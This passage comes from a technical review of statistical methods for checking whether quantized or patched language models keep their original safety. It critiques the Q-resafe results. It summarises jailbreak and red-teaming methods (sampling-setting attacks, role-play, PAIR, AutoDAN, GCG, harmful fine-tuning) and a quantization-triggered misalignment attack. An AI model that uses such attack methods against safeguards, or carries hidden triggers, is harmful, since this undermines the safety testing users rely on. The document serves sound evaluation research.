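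Felicio's texts were mathematics problems, exam questions, encyclopedia articles and code, so it is unclear how well the ratio holds for harmful requests. Both models also read the same text at every step, but in use their replies diverge after the first different token. Averaging over tokens can also hide differences at the tokens that decide whether a model refuses. If total variation is 0.5 at the first token of a 100-token reply and zero after that, the average is 0.005. A tester who wants this kind of match should measure it on the stress-test prompts and report the first few tokens separately.

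In principle, the strongest definition of a match can be that the two models have similar distributions of replies. If the total variation distance between their distributions of complete replies to a prompt were at most 0.02, their chances of giving a harmful answer could not differ by more than 2 percentage points under any labeling rule. But nobody can list every possible reply, so testers usually compare labels instead.

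### Testing for a difference and testing for a match

When two models answer the same prompts, their labels are paired. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the patched model fails, c the number on which only the original fails, and n the total number of prompts. The gap between their failure rates is (b − c) ÷ n.

The McNemar test checks whether the discordant prompts lean in one direction. If the two models had the same true ASR, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test is

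p = 2 × the probability of getting at most the smaller of b and c heads in b + c fair tosses

with p capped at 1. Prompts on which the models agree don't enter the calculation. By convention, p below 0.05 counts as a significant difference. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of math tutoring, explains why a test for two independent samples would be wrong for such data: the pairing is the whole point of the design.

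A large p does not show that the models match, because a small test can miss a large difference. To support a match, the tester has to rule out gaps as large as the margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against a gap of 3 points or more and the other against a gap of −3 points or less, each with a 5% risk of error. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets out both tests for a different problem and gives the equivalent shortcut: the models are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% on each side. For paired labels a simple version is

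90% interval = gap ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For non-inferiority, only the upper end has to be below the margin.

Suppose the original fails on 8 of 400 prompts and the patched model on 14. Their attack success rates are 2.0% and 3.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. Whether the patched model matches the original depends on how their failures overlap.

| | The 8 lie among the 14 | No failures in common |
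|---|---|---|
| Only the patched model fails (b) | 6 | 14 |
| Only the original fails (c) | 0 | 8 |
| Churn | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.031 | p = 0.29 |
| 90% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 2.5 points | −0.4 to 3.4 points |
| Significantly different? | Yes | No |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | Yes | No |

In the first column, all six discordant prompts went against the patched model. If each were a fair coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 64, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The patched model is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. In the second column, the 14 to 8 split could easily be luck, but the data are too noisy to rule out a gap above 3 points, so we can't conclude that the models differ or that they are equivalent. An ordinary test for independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.2 in both cases because it ignores the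 overlap between the two models' results.

A tester who treated "no significant difference" as a match would reject the first patched model and accept the second. Both decisions would be wrong if a gap below 3 points is acceptable. The tester could also make a match more likely by using fewer prompts. If the two models' results differed on only two prompts, and the patched model did worse on both, p would still be 0.5.

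Both combinations occur in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, reports significant differences for four models whose scores were equivalent within 10 points. In Singh's records, 69% of comparisons from an older archive and 78% from a newer one were neither significantly different nor equivalent within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

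The simple interval is unreliable when there are few discordant prompts. A better interval, developed by the statistician Toshiro Tango, runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 points for the first pair. The models are still equivalent within 3 points, but by a narrow margin.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa et al., 2026) applies these methods to a related repair for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Running fewer experts saves time but weakened refusal in some models. The repair runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and is meant to restore the original's refusal rate, not exceed it. On 889 new requests wrapped in a jailbreak, using fewer experts raised the ASR of three models by 5.8 to 21.4 points. With the repair, the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points, and two of the three models were non-inferior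 to their originals.

### Choosing the margin

Statistics alone cannot set the margin, because it depends on how much extra harm is acceptable. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable when the original fails often. Kaya used that margin, and some of the originals in that study had rates of 18% and 45%. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 0.3% on AdvBench, so the same margin would allow the patched model to reach 5.3%, almost eighteen times the original's rate. On 520 prompts, that is a rise from one or two harmful answers to about 27.

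One alternative is to limit the ratio of the two rates, for example by requiring that the patched model's ASR be less than double the original's. For a baseline of 0.3%, the margin is then 0.3 points, which takes many more prompts to test. Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts:

prompts needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn ÷ margin²

Churn and margin are proportions, so 3 points is 0.03. The formula gives an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the true gap is zero. For equivalence, where both ends of the interval must fall inside the margin, 0.842 should be 1.282. Singh uses 0.842 for equivalence too, which reduces the chance of success to about 60%.

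Suppose the patched model also has an ASR of 0.3% and the two models never fail on the same prompt, so churn is 0.6%. Showing non-inferiority with a margin of 0.3 points would take about 4,100 prompts. The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare, but AdvBench's 520 prompts are clearly too few.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the true gap. With churn of 5.5% and a margin of 3 points, as in the second pair above, testing equivalence takes about 520 prompts if the true gap is zero. If the gap is 1.5 points, it takes about 1,500, because the gap is already half the margin.

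The margin also has a practical lower limit. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified originals with the prompts in a different order, and the ASR moved by as much as 2.75 points. With a smaller margin, an original might fail to match itself in the same setup.

Testers have to fix the margin before they see the results. The interval for the second pair reached 3.4 points, so anyone who chose a margin of 4 after seeing it could announce a match. Testers should also compare later versions with the original. If each new patched model only had to come within 3 points of the previous one, three updates could add almost 9 points to the ASR without failing a test.

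### What zero failures can prove

A patched model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench's 520 prompts could still have a true attack success rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − r)⁵²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 0.57%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%.

That is strong evidence of non-inferiority with a margin of 1 point. But 0.57% is almost twice the original Llama's measured rate of 0.3%, so the result doesn't show that the patched model is at least as safe as the original. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.3% would have no failures on 520 prompts about one time in five. If the original failed on two of the prompts and the patched model on none, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.5. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%, a tester would need about 1,000 prompts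 without a failure.

These limits hold only if the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, so a perfect score on AdvBench's plain instructions puts no limit on the ASR in a jailbreak test.

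## What makes a safety test harder, and what each kind reveals

Testers can make refusal harder by keeping the harmful request but changing something around it, such as the wording, the language or the sampling settings.

### Seven kinds of stress test

| Stress test | What the tester changes | What a higher ASR for the patched model would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings and repeated attempts | How randomly the software picks tokens, and how many replies it draws | Refusal wins by a smaller margin |
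| Role-play instructions | The prompt assigns a character or rules that rule out refusing | Instructions override refusal more easily |
| In-the-wild jailbreak prompts | The request uses tactics seen in real use | Tactics already in circulation work better |
| Supplied start of the reply | The reply already begins with compliant words | The model recovers less often from a bad start |
| Other languages | The request is in Korean or Arabic, for example | The patch restored refusal mainly in the language of its calibration data |
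| Automatically optimized prompts | A program searches for wording that defeats refusal | A determined attacker would succeed more often |
| Multi-turn conversations | The request unfolds over several messages | Refusal wears down faster under pressure |

A patch can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a patch that only makes the model more likely to open with a refusal would do well on plain requests, but it would have no effect when the test uses a supplied start, which skips the opening. Kaya used supplied starts to probe for this weakness and did not consider them a realistic attack on a local model, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

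Role-play puts a model's learned tendency to follow instructions in conflict with its learned refusal of harmful requests. A patch that trains on harmless conversations might strengthen instruction-following more than refusal. In-the-wild prompts use this kind of conflict along with other tactics, and are closer to what a deployed model will encounter. But they are public, so the developer of a patch may have trained on them.

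Tests in other languages check for gaps in safety training outside English. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness among the known routes to a jailbreak. Al Hakim and colleagues include Korean and Arabic in their tests of quantized models. A tester also has to check that the patched model still writes the language properly. If quantization has damaged its Korean, it may answer a harmful request with nonsense, and a judge may count that as safe.

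In a multi-turn test, the user spreads the request over several messages or keeps pressing after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells security products. Single-turn and multi-turn tests together ranked the models differently than either kind did alone. A small gap between the patched model and the original on single messages is therefore weak evidence about longer conversations.

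Multi-turn evidence on quantized models is thin. Banterhearts' self-published report *Multi-Turn Jailbreak Susceptibility Under Quantization* (2026) covers four small models, six GGUF formats and eight conversational strategies in 9,600 first-phase conversations. If these are spread evenly, each combination has 50 conversations, so one conversation changes its ASR by 2 points. Multi-turn comparisons are also difficult because once the two models' first replies differ, a simulated user who reacts to them will send different second messages. A fixed script keeps the messages identical, but they may no longer fit the replies.

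Test conditions can also change a test's difficulty unintentionally. Wang and colleagues added example exchanges to the prompt and measured how often models stayed safe. The examples raised the safety rate by up to 4.5% when the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but lowered it by up to 21.2% when the system prompt gave the model the task of answering safely. If the original model's published evaluation and the patched model's test used different system prompts, the gap in their results may come from the prompts.

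### Temperature and repeated attempts

Changing the sampling settings can make a safety test harder without changing the prompt. One such setting is temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing such settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful replies. It also notes that JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, three prompt sets for measuring refusal, do not specify how to keep refusal stable as the temperature changes.

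A higher temperature makes the test harder for some models but not others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaging over five random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices). The Llama-based models were always more harmful at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Chen and colleagues give an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, though one example could be luck. A tester should therefore try several temperatures rather than assume the highest is the worst case.

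Repeated attempts make small differences larger. If each attempt at a request has probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen and colleagues drew 49 replies per request under varied sampling settings. With that many replies, a 1% chance of harm per reply gives a 39% chance of at least one harmful answer, and a 2% chance gives 63%. If the original is at 1% and the patched model at 2%, the gap is 1 percentage point when the tester averages over all replies and 24 points when one harmful reply counts as a successful attack. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience. Testers have to report which one they use.

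Sampling also makes individual labels unstable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some of these 20 configurations and compliance under others. A tester who draws one reply per prompt sees only one of these outcomes.

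Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, asked whether quantization and high temperature worsen each other's effects on safety. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models together labeled about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 from each of the 161 configurations.

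For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's ASR was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect ran from −0.195 to +0.045, and they describe the effect as largely sub-additive.

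Temperature mainly affected stability. For vulnerable models, the rate at which decisions flipped between refusal and compliance reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average ASR changed little. Suppose, for example, that a model always refuses 90 of 100 prompts and answers the other ten half the time. Its ASR will be about 5% in every run. But if the tester draws five replies per prompt, each of those ten prompts has a 94% chance of producing both refusals and harmful answers, so about nine of the 100 prompts will flip.

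Prasad and Pal conclude that safety claims at high temperatures should include stability over several replies as well as the average ASR. At such temperatures, requiring the patched model to get the same label as the original on every prompt is too strict, because with one reply per prompt, two runs of the original could often get different labels.

### Leaving room for a difference

A test can be too easy or too hard to separate two models. The gap between their ASRs has to be small if both models refuse almost everything and their ASRs are near 0% (a floor effect), or if both comply almost every time and their ASRs are near 100% (a ceiling effect).

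The table shows five invented tests of the same two models. The odds of a harmful answer are its probability divided by the probability of any other reply. In every test, the patched model's odds are twice the original's.

| Invented test | Original's ASR | Patched model's ASR | Gap (points) | Extra harmful answers in 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mild role-play | 5.0% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 18 |
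| Strong jailbreak | 40.0% | 57.1% | 17.1 | 69 |
| Strong jailbreak with a supplied start | 95.0% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 10 |
| Optimized attack | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 | 1 |

With a margin of 3 points, the true gap counts as a match in the first test and the last two, although the patch has weakened refusal by the same factor in every test. Someone whose users send only plain requests could rely on the small gap there, but it doesn't predict the 17-point gap under a strong jailbreak. In the last two tests, the models match because neither refuses.

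Floor effects also appear in real tests. Kaya found that 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied 6.8 points more often than its original when the reply began with two supplied tokens. With no supplied tokens, the original almost never complied and the difference was smaller. In Prasad and Pal's study, SmolLM3-3B's rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, which multiplied its odds by about 2.5. The same factor would raise a model from 1% to only 2.4%, and all the other models in the study started out safer. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) introduced a prompt set, OpenSafetyMini, partly because older ones had become too easy for modern models.

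To leave room for a difference to show, a tester can adjust the difficulty until the original fails on a moderate share of prompts, perhaps 20% to 60%. The tester should do this using only the original, on prompts that won't appear in the final test. Someone who adjusts the difficulty after seeing the patched model's results could choose the test that gives the smallest gap. A moderate failure rate also allows more churn, so the test needs more prompts. With churn of 15% and a margin of 3 points, Singh's formula for non-inferiority gives about 1,030 prompts if the true gap is zero.

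In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) used two tests that started from very different rates. They gave Qwen3-4B and three quantized copies 300 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 300 from DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with deceptive requests. They included five examples with each prompt because this made the replies more coherent, and used a DeepSeek model to judge the replies.

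| Share of requests with a harmful or deceptive reply | Original, 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | INT4, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| DeceptionBench | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

INT4, which rounds the weights without AWQ's protection, raised the rate by 4.3 points on SORRY-Bench and 11.0 points on DeceptionBench. AWQ, also a 4-bit method, lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench by 3.7 points. A different benchmark or 4-bit method could therefore have changed the conclusion about whether quantization harms this model.

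Agnihotri and colleagues think DeceptionBench shows the larger effect because its requests are subtler and sometimes morally gray. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the two benchmarks had different starting rates. On SORRY-Bench, INT4 multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 1.36. The same factor on DeceptionBench would have raised the rate from 42.7% to 50.4%, which is 7.7 of the 11 points. In a separate experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues used a different judge on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, and the rate rose from 35.9% for the original to 44.1% for INT4. This 8.2-point rise was almost twice the first SORRY-Bench result, but the odds grew by a factor of 1.41, close to the earlier 1.36.

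Agnihotri and colleagues did not repeat runs with different seeds or report confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that this makes close results hard to tell from noise. The rise on SORRY-Bench was 13 more harmful replies out of 300. By the exact McNemar test, that is significant only if the two models' labels differed on about 37 prompts (12%) or fewer. Even 8-bit copies in Kaya's study had churn of up to 10%, so the rise may or may not be significant. The rise on DeceptionBench was 33 replies, which would be significant unless the models disagreed on the great majority of prompts.

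Results can also be hard to interpret when the original model's compliance rate is middling. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, complied with 56.7% of 450 SORRY-Bench requests at 16 bits and 77.6% at INT4. Agnihotri and colleagues also checked for replies in which more than 30% of three-word sequences were repeats. These made up 3.1% of the original's replies and 42% of the INT4 copy's. The INT4 copy's compliance and repetition rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 88 of its 450 replies were both highly repetitive and judged compliant. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a loss of coherence.

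### Replayed attacks and adapted attacks

An automated attack searches for prompts that work on a particular model. A tester can run the search on the original model and replay the successful prompts on the patched one, or run a new search on the patched model. Replaying takes less compute and shows whether known attacks still work, but only a new search looks for the patched model's own worst case.

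In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured how much this choice matters for an unpatched quantized model. They wrote 56 questions on seven topics at eight levels of severity and attacked Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with several methods. People labeled the replies. In one method, PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each attempt; the researchers allowed five parallel searches of five rounds each. AutoDAN generates complete jailbreak prompts, and GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to the request.

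| Attack | Original | Replayed on AWQ copy | Replayed on GPTQ copy | Adapted to AWQ copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 66.1% |

The AWQ copy looks far safer than the original when tested only with replayed attacks, with attack success rates 28 to 50 points lower. When Belkhiter and colleagues ran the attacks directly on the AWQ copy, its success rates were 20 to 23 points higher than with replayed attacks. This closed most of the gap with the original for PAIR and AutoDAN, and almost half of it for GCG.

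Part of the drop under replay could occur even if the model had not changed. A prompt enters the replay set because it worked on the original at least once. If the model samples its replies, a prompt that succeeds half the time may be saved after one success, and replaying it on the same original would then fail half the time. A tester can measure this effect by replaying the saved prompts on the original with a new random seed. Belkhiter and colleagues report no such control, so their replay figures may overstate how much quantization increased the model's resistance.

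The ceiling also affects this comparison. AutoDAN succeeded on all 56 questions with the original, so the AWQ copy could only match the original or resist more attacks. It resisted four, but four changes in one direction give p = 0.125 on the exact McNemar test, which is weak evidence of a real improvement. The adapted GCG attack succeeded on 15 fewer questions with the AWQ copy than with the original, a difference that is significant regardless of how many questions both models failed on.

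Belkhiter and colleagues also suggest that quantization can make a model more vulnerable to direct attacks, but their human labels give this little support. The AWQ copy did worse than the original only on plain questions with no attack, where harmful answers rose from 19 to 25 out of 56. It did as well as the original or better on all six attacks. For PAIR, the human labels showed attack success falling from 94.6% on the original to 85.7% on the AWQ copy, while a keyword list showed it rising from 92.9% to 98.2%.

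Another reason for caution is that the lower severity levels include harmless questions, such as how to take a good photograph or stop a computer program. Answering them is not a safety failure, yet AutoDAN's 100% must include those answers. The study shows clearly that replayed and adapted attacks can give very different numbers, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the AWQ copy is.

Replay can also miss weaknesses that only the quantized copy has. Agnihotri and colleagues found that some inputs are harmless to the full-precision model but jailbreak its quantized copy. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) showed that an attacker can also prepare a whole model to behave safely until someone quantizes it.

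To compare worst cases fairly, the tester searches for attacks separately on the original and the patched model, using the same number of attempts, starting prompts and stopping rule. If the search gets 25 attempts per request on the original and 100 on the patched model, the extra attempts alone could make the patched model look less safe. The tester also needs to search again after each new version of the patch, since prompts that defeated an earlier version are replayed attacks when used on the next.

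Even an adapted attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might find more failures. A low ASR could mean that the patched model is resistant or that the search was poor. Running the same search on the original helps to distinguish the two. If it succeeds on 40% of requests with the original and 5% with the patched model, the search can work, though it may suit the original better. If it succeeds on 2% with both, the rates are too low to show whether the models differ, and the tester needs a stronger attack before claiming a match.

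## What the Q-resafe tests compared and found

Chen and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They claim that Q-resafe brings the safety of quantized models back in line with their originals, "even under challenging evaluation scenarios". On their project page, they write that compressed models stay as safe as they were before compression.

The results support the claim only if the original and patched models are tested under the same conditions and the patched model is made with the patch the paper proposes. The comparison also needs the right baseline, measurements precise enough to rule out a large gap between the models, and tests hard enough to reveal a gap.

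### Changed sampling settings

The hardest test in the paper is a sampling attack that Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). The attacker changes how the software picks each token, without changing the request or the weights. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

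Limiting a model to fewer choices with a lower top-p can make an unsafe reply more likely. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open with "I can't" (45%), "Sure" (30%), "I'm sorry" (15%) or "Unfortunately" (10%). A top-p of 0.95 keeps all four openings, so the chance of "Sure" stays at 30%, but a top-p of 0.7 keeps only the first two, which raises it to 40%.

The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama, with gaps from the original model in percentage points. The repaired model is a "protected" copy, in which the weights that Q-resafe scores highest stay at 16 bits and the rest are reduced to 4 bits.

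| Setting | Original | Plain AWQ, 4-bit | Gap | Protected copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | +7.3 | 30.6% | +0.8 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | +4.5 | 25.7% | −0.1 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | +12.1 | 26.4% | +0.3 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | +16.8 | 18.4% | +0.2 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | +13.0 | 23.8% | +1.3 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | +17.3 | 25.0% | −0.1 |

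This is the strongest evidence in the paper because both models were tested at the same settings, the original fails often enough for a difference to show, and the repair removes nearly all of the gap. For Gemma, plain 4-bit AWQ raised ASR by 5.7 to 7.5 points, while the protected copy raised it by 0.3 to 0.8. The protected 8-bit Llama copy had a lower ASR than the original at every setting, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. On these figures it is no less safe than the original, though at a temperature of 0.7 the difference exceeds a 3-point equivalence margin.

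The six settings test the same models and presumably the same requests, so they are not independent confirmations. The attack was also a weak test for Gemma, because the original model's ASR was 9.2% without it and at most 10.4% with it.

Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues compare results from different conditions. They set the AWQ copy's ASR of 42.4% under the sampling attack beside the original Llama's 0.3% without that attack. The original scored 25.1% under the sampling attack, so about 25 points of the 42-point difference come from changing the test and 17 from quantizing the model.

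The text of the paper has a similar problem. It describes a rise from 29.8% to 42.4% at a temperature of 0.95, but the second figure was measured at a top-p of 0.7. Each figure is that model's worst result, so the comparison could be defended as showing what an attacker free to choose the settings would get. By that measure, plain AWQ adds 12.6 points and the protected copy adds 0.8. But Chen and colleagues don't present it that way, and the 9.4% they give for the original Gemma in the same passage is not its worst result.

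The original Llama's jump from 0.3% to between 18% and 30% also needs explaining, because its default settings, which Chen and colleagues give as a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, are close to some of the settings in the attack. The way they chose which of the 49 replies per request to score may partly explain the jump. GPT-4 selected the highest-scoring reply, but they don't explain what a high score means or how the 49 replies relate to the six settings. If GPT-4 selected the most harmful reply, the test measured whether any of several attempts succeeded, and a much higher rate would be expected.

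The rate for an unquantized Llama varies between studies too. In *MOMAT*, a paper on filtering harmful prompts, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) report 28.1% for a 16-bit Llama-2-7B on AdvBench and 32.5% for a copy with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. These figures are weak evidence because they don't say whether they used the chat version, and their text also gives 28.1% as the rate for the quantized copy.

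In an independent test that also varied the sampling settings, Al Hakim and colleagues did not find the same damage to Gemma on a different set of harmful prompts, HEx-PHI. The original Gemma-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 9.3%, close to its rate in the Q-resafe tests, but the 4-bit AWQ copy had 8.7%, where Chen and colleagues found 15% to 18%. On another prompt set, Do-Not-Answer, AWQ raised Gemma's ASR from 5.4% to 8.0%. The amount of damage for a patch to repair therefore depends on the test.

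### The patch in the sampling test

The protected copy in the sampling test did not go through preference training, the central step of the patch that Chen and colleagues propose. They left this step out to make the comparison with AWQ fair, since AWQ involves no fine-tuning. Their project page lists the two procedures separately.

The close match under changed sampling settings is therefore evidence for protecting weights. The paper has no such result for the preference-trained patch, which could behave differently under the attack. Preference training may make a refusal the most likely opening but still leave a compliant one likely enough that random sampling could produce it.

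Protection also makes the quantized copy larger, but Chen and colleagues don't report the protected copy's size. The original Llama takes up 12.6 GB in the paper's tables. If the default share of 60% applied, the protected copy would average 11.2 bits per weight and need about 8.8 GB, compared with 2.8 to 3.5 GB for the other 4-bit copies. A copy that keeps most of the original's weights unchanged has an advantage in matching the original, so a fair comparison would use another copy of the same size.

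Plain 8-bit AWQ increased Llama's ASR by 3.4 to 15.9 points, although rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little. By contrast, Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same rates as their originals. Al Hakim and colleagues found that LLM.int8(), another 8-bit method, changed the ASR on HEx-PHI by at most 1 point for each of three models. Something other than rounding, such as a difference in software or prompt format, may have contributed to the increase with AWQ. If so, the repair may have worked partly by avoiding that problem rather than by protecting the right weights.

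Al Hakim and colleagues also rebuilt the protection method from its published description and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of weights kept at 16 bits | ASR, Do-Not-Answer | ASR, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (original) | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| 0% (plain AWQ) | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Plain AWQ did not make this model less safe on either test, so the experiment could not show whether protection repairs damage. On Do-Not-Answer, the original and the plain AWQ copy both scored about 6%, while all three protected copies scored about 4% or less. Users may welcome the lower rate, but the partly protected copies match the original less closely than the unprotected copy does. This suggests that protecting more weights does not necessarily bring a copy closer to the original.

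### Harmful calibration data and the choice of baseline

Chen and colleagues changed the calibration data for methods that involve fine-tuning. One set contained 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Another contained ten role-play conversations that are not toxic in themselves but teach the model to obey without question. The table shows the results for Llama with the harmful set. All quantized copies are 4-bit.

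| Model | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fine-tuned on harmful examples | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| AQLM copy | 77.4% | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| LLM-QAT copy | 71.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| QLoRA copy | 85.3% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Q-resafe copy | 13.5% | 13.9% | 14.1% |

The untouched original, which never saw these examples, had an ASR of 0.3%. Whether Q-resafe succeeded depends on which model serves as the baseline:

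- Against the unpatched copies, Q-resafe lowers ASR by 58 to 82 points. This comparison shows whether it is worth using when the calibration data are harmful.
- Against the fine-tuned original, the patched copy is 37 to 66 points lower. This comparison shows whether it withstands harmful data better than a 16-bit model does.
- Against the untouched original, the patched copy is 13 to 14 points higher. Only this comparison shows whether people can still rely on the original's safety tests.

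The last result shows that the patched Llama model does not match the original under any reasonable margin. On 520 requests, the patched model would give about 70 harmful answers, compared with one or two from the original. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe a similar increase of 13.3 points, with role-play data, as effectively restoring safety.

Gemma did better with the harmful set. Its patched 4-bit copy scored 10.4% to 11.0%, compared with 9.2% for the untouched original and 42.3% to 70.0% for the fine-tuned one. With the role-play data it scored 14.1% to 14.9%, about 5 to 6 points above the untouched original.

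The comparison with the fine-tuned original is also less fair than it looks. Q-resafe's preferred replies come from the full-precision original, which refuses most harmful requests, so Q-resafe would mainly train the quantized copy to refuse, while the fine-tuned original learned to give the harmful answers. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the quantized copy had also learned from those answers before the patch. If it had, the patch reversed a great deal of damage, but if it hadn't, much of the difference comes from the training data.

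The harmful training examples come from AdvBench, which is also the main test set, and Chen and colleagues don't describe removing them before testing. With 100 examples, up to 19% of the 520 test prompts could have appeared in training. If the patched Llama copy refused all 100 of those prompts, its overall harmful-response rate of 14.1% would mean a rate of about 17.5% on the other 420.

### Figures from an earlier study

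The rates for the original Llama closely match those in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of how easily fine-tuning removes a 16-bit model's refusals. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 100 harmful examples, or on ten role-play conversations in which the model became an "absolutely obedient agent".

| Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
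|---|---|---|
| Before training on harmful examples | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Before training on role-play | 0% | 0.3% |
| Role-play, 3 passes | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Role-play, 5 passes | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Role-play, 10 passes | 68.2% | 68.2% |

The six rates after fine-tuning match those in the earlier study, except that the figures for 50 and 100 examples are swapped. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The simplest explanation is that Chen and colleagues, who cite the earlier study as a model for their safety tests, reused its figures.

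The two studies describe different tests. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. They set temperature and top-p to 0 to reduce randomness. Chen and colleagues describe using AdvBench's 520 requests and the model's default sampling settings, and they apparently used a different main judge.

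The arithmetic also suggests that the smaller set was used. One harmful answer in 330 is 0.3%, while a single pass through 520 requests can give 0.2% or 0.4% but not 0.3%. This is only a hint, since averaging several passes could produce 0.3%. The patched copy's 1.6% doesn't fit a single pass through either set.

If Chen and colleagues did reuse the figures, the patched Llama copy and its original were given different tests, so the difference between their scores is not the true gap. The true gap could be larger or smaller. For example, if the original scored 1% on the patched copy's test, the copy's 1.8% with harmless calibration data would be only 0.8 points higher. Chen and colleagues may have used the earlier prompts for some of their own tests, since one of their figures divides the results into 11 categories based on OpenAI's policy. Even then, the scores would be comparable only if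 the judge and the sampling settings were also the same.

The reused figures might also explain part of the original Llama's jump under the sampling attack, since the 0.3% would come from a test with almost no randomness. They do not affect the comparison across the six sampling settings, because the original model's rates at those settings do not appear in the earlier paper. They do not affect the Gemma results either, because Qi and colleagues tested only Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

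### Harmless calibration data and the size of the uncertainty

The most direct test of the proposed patch uses preference training on harmless UltraChat conversations and compares the resulting model with the untouched original. The unpatched copies in the table were made with AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA.

| Model | Original | Patched, 8-bit | Patched, 4-bit | Unpatched, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
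| Llama | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 16.9% to 42.5% |
| Gemma | 9.2% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 20.7% to 39.1% |

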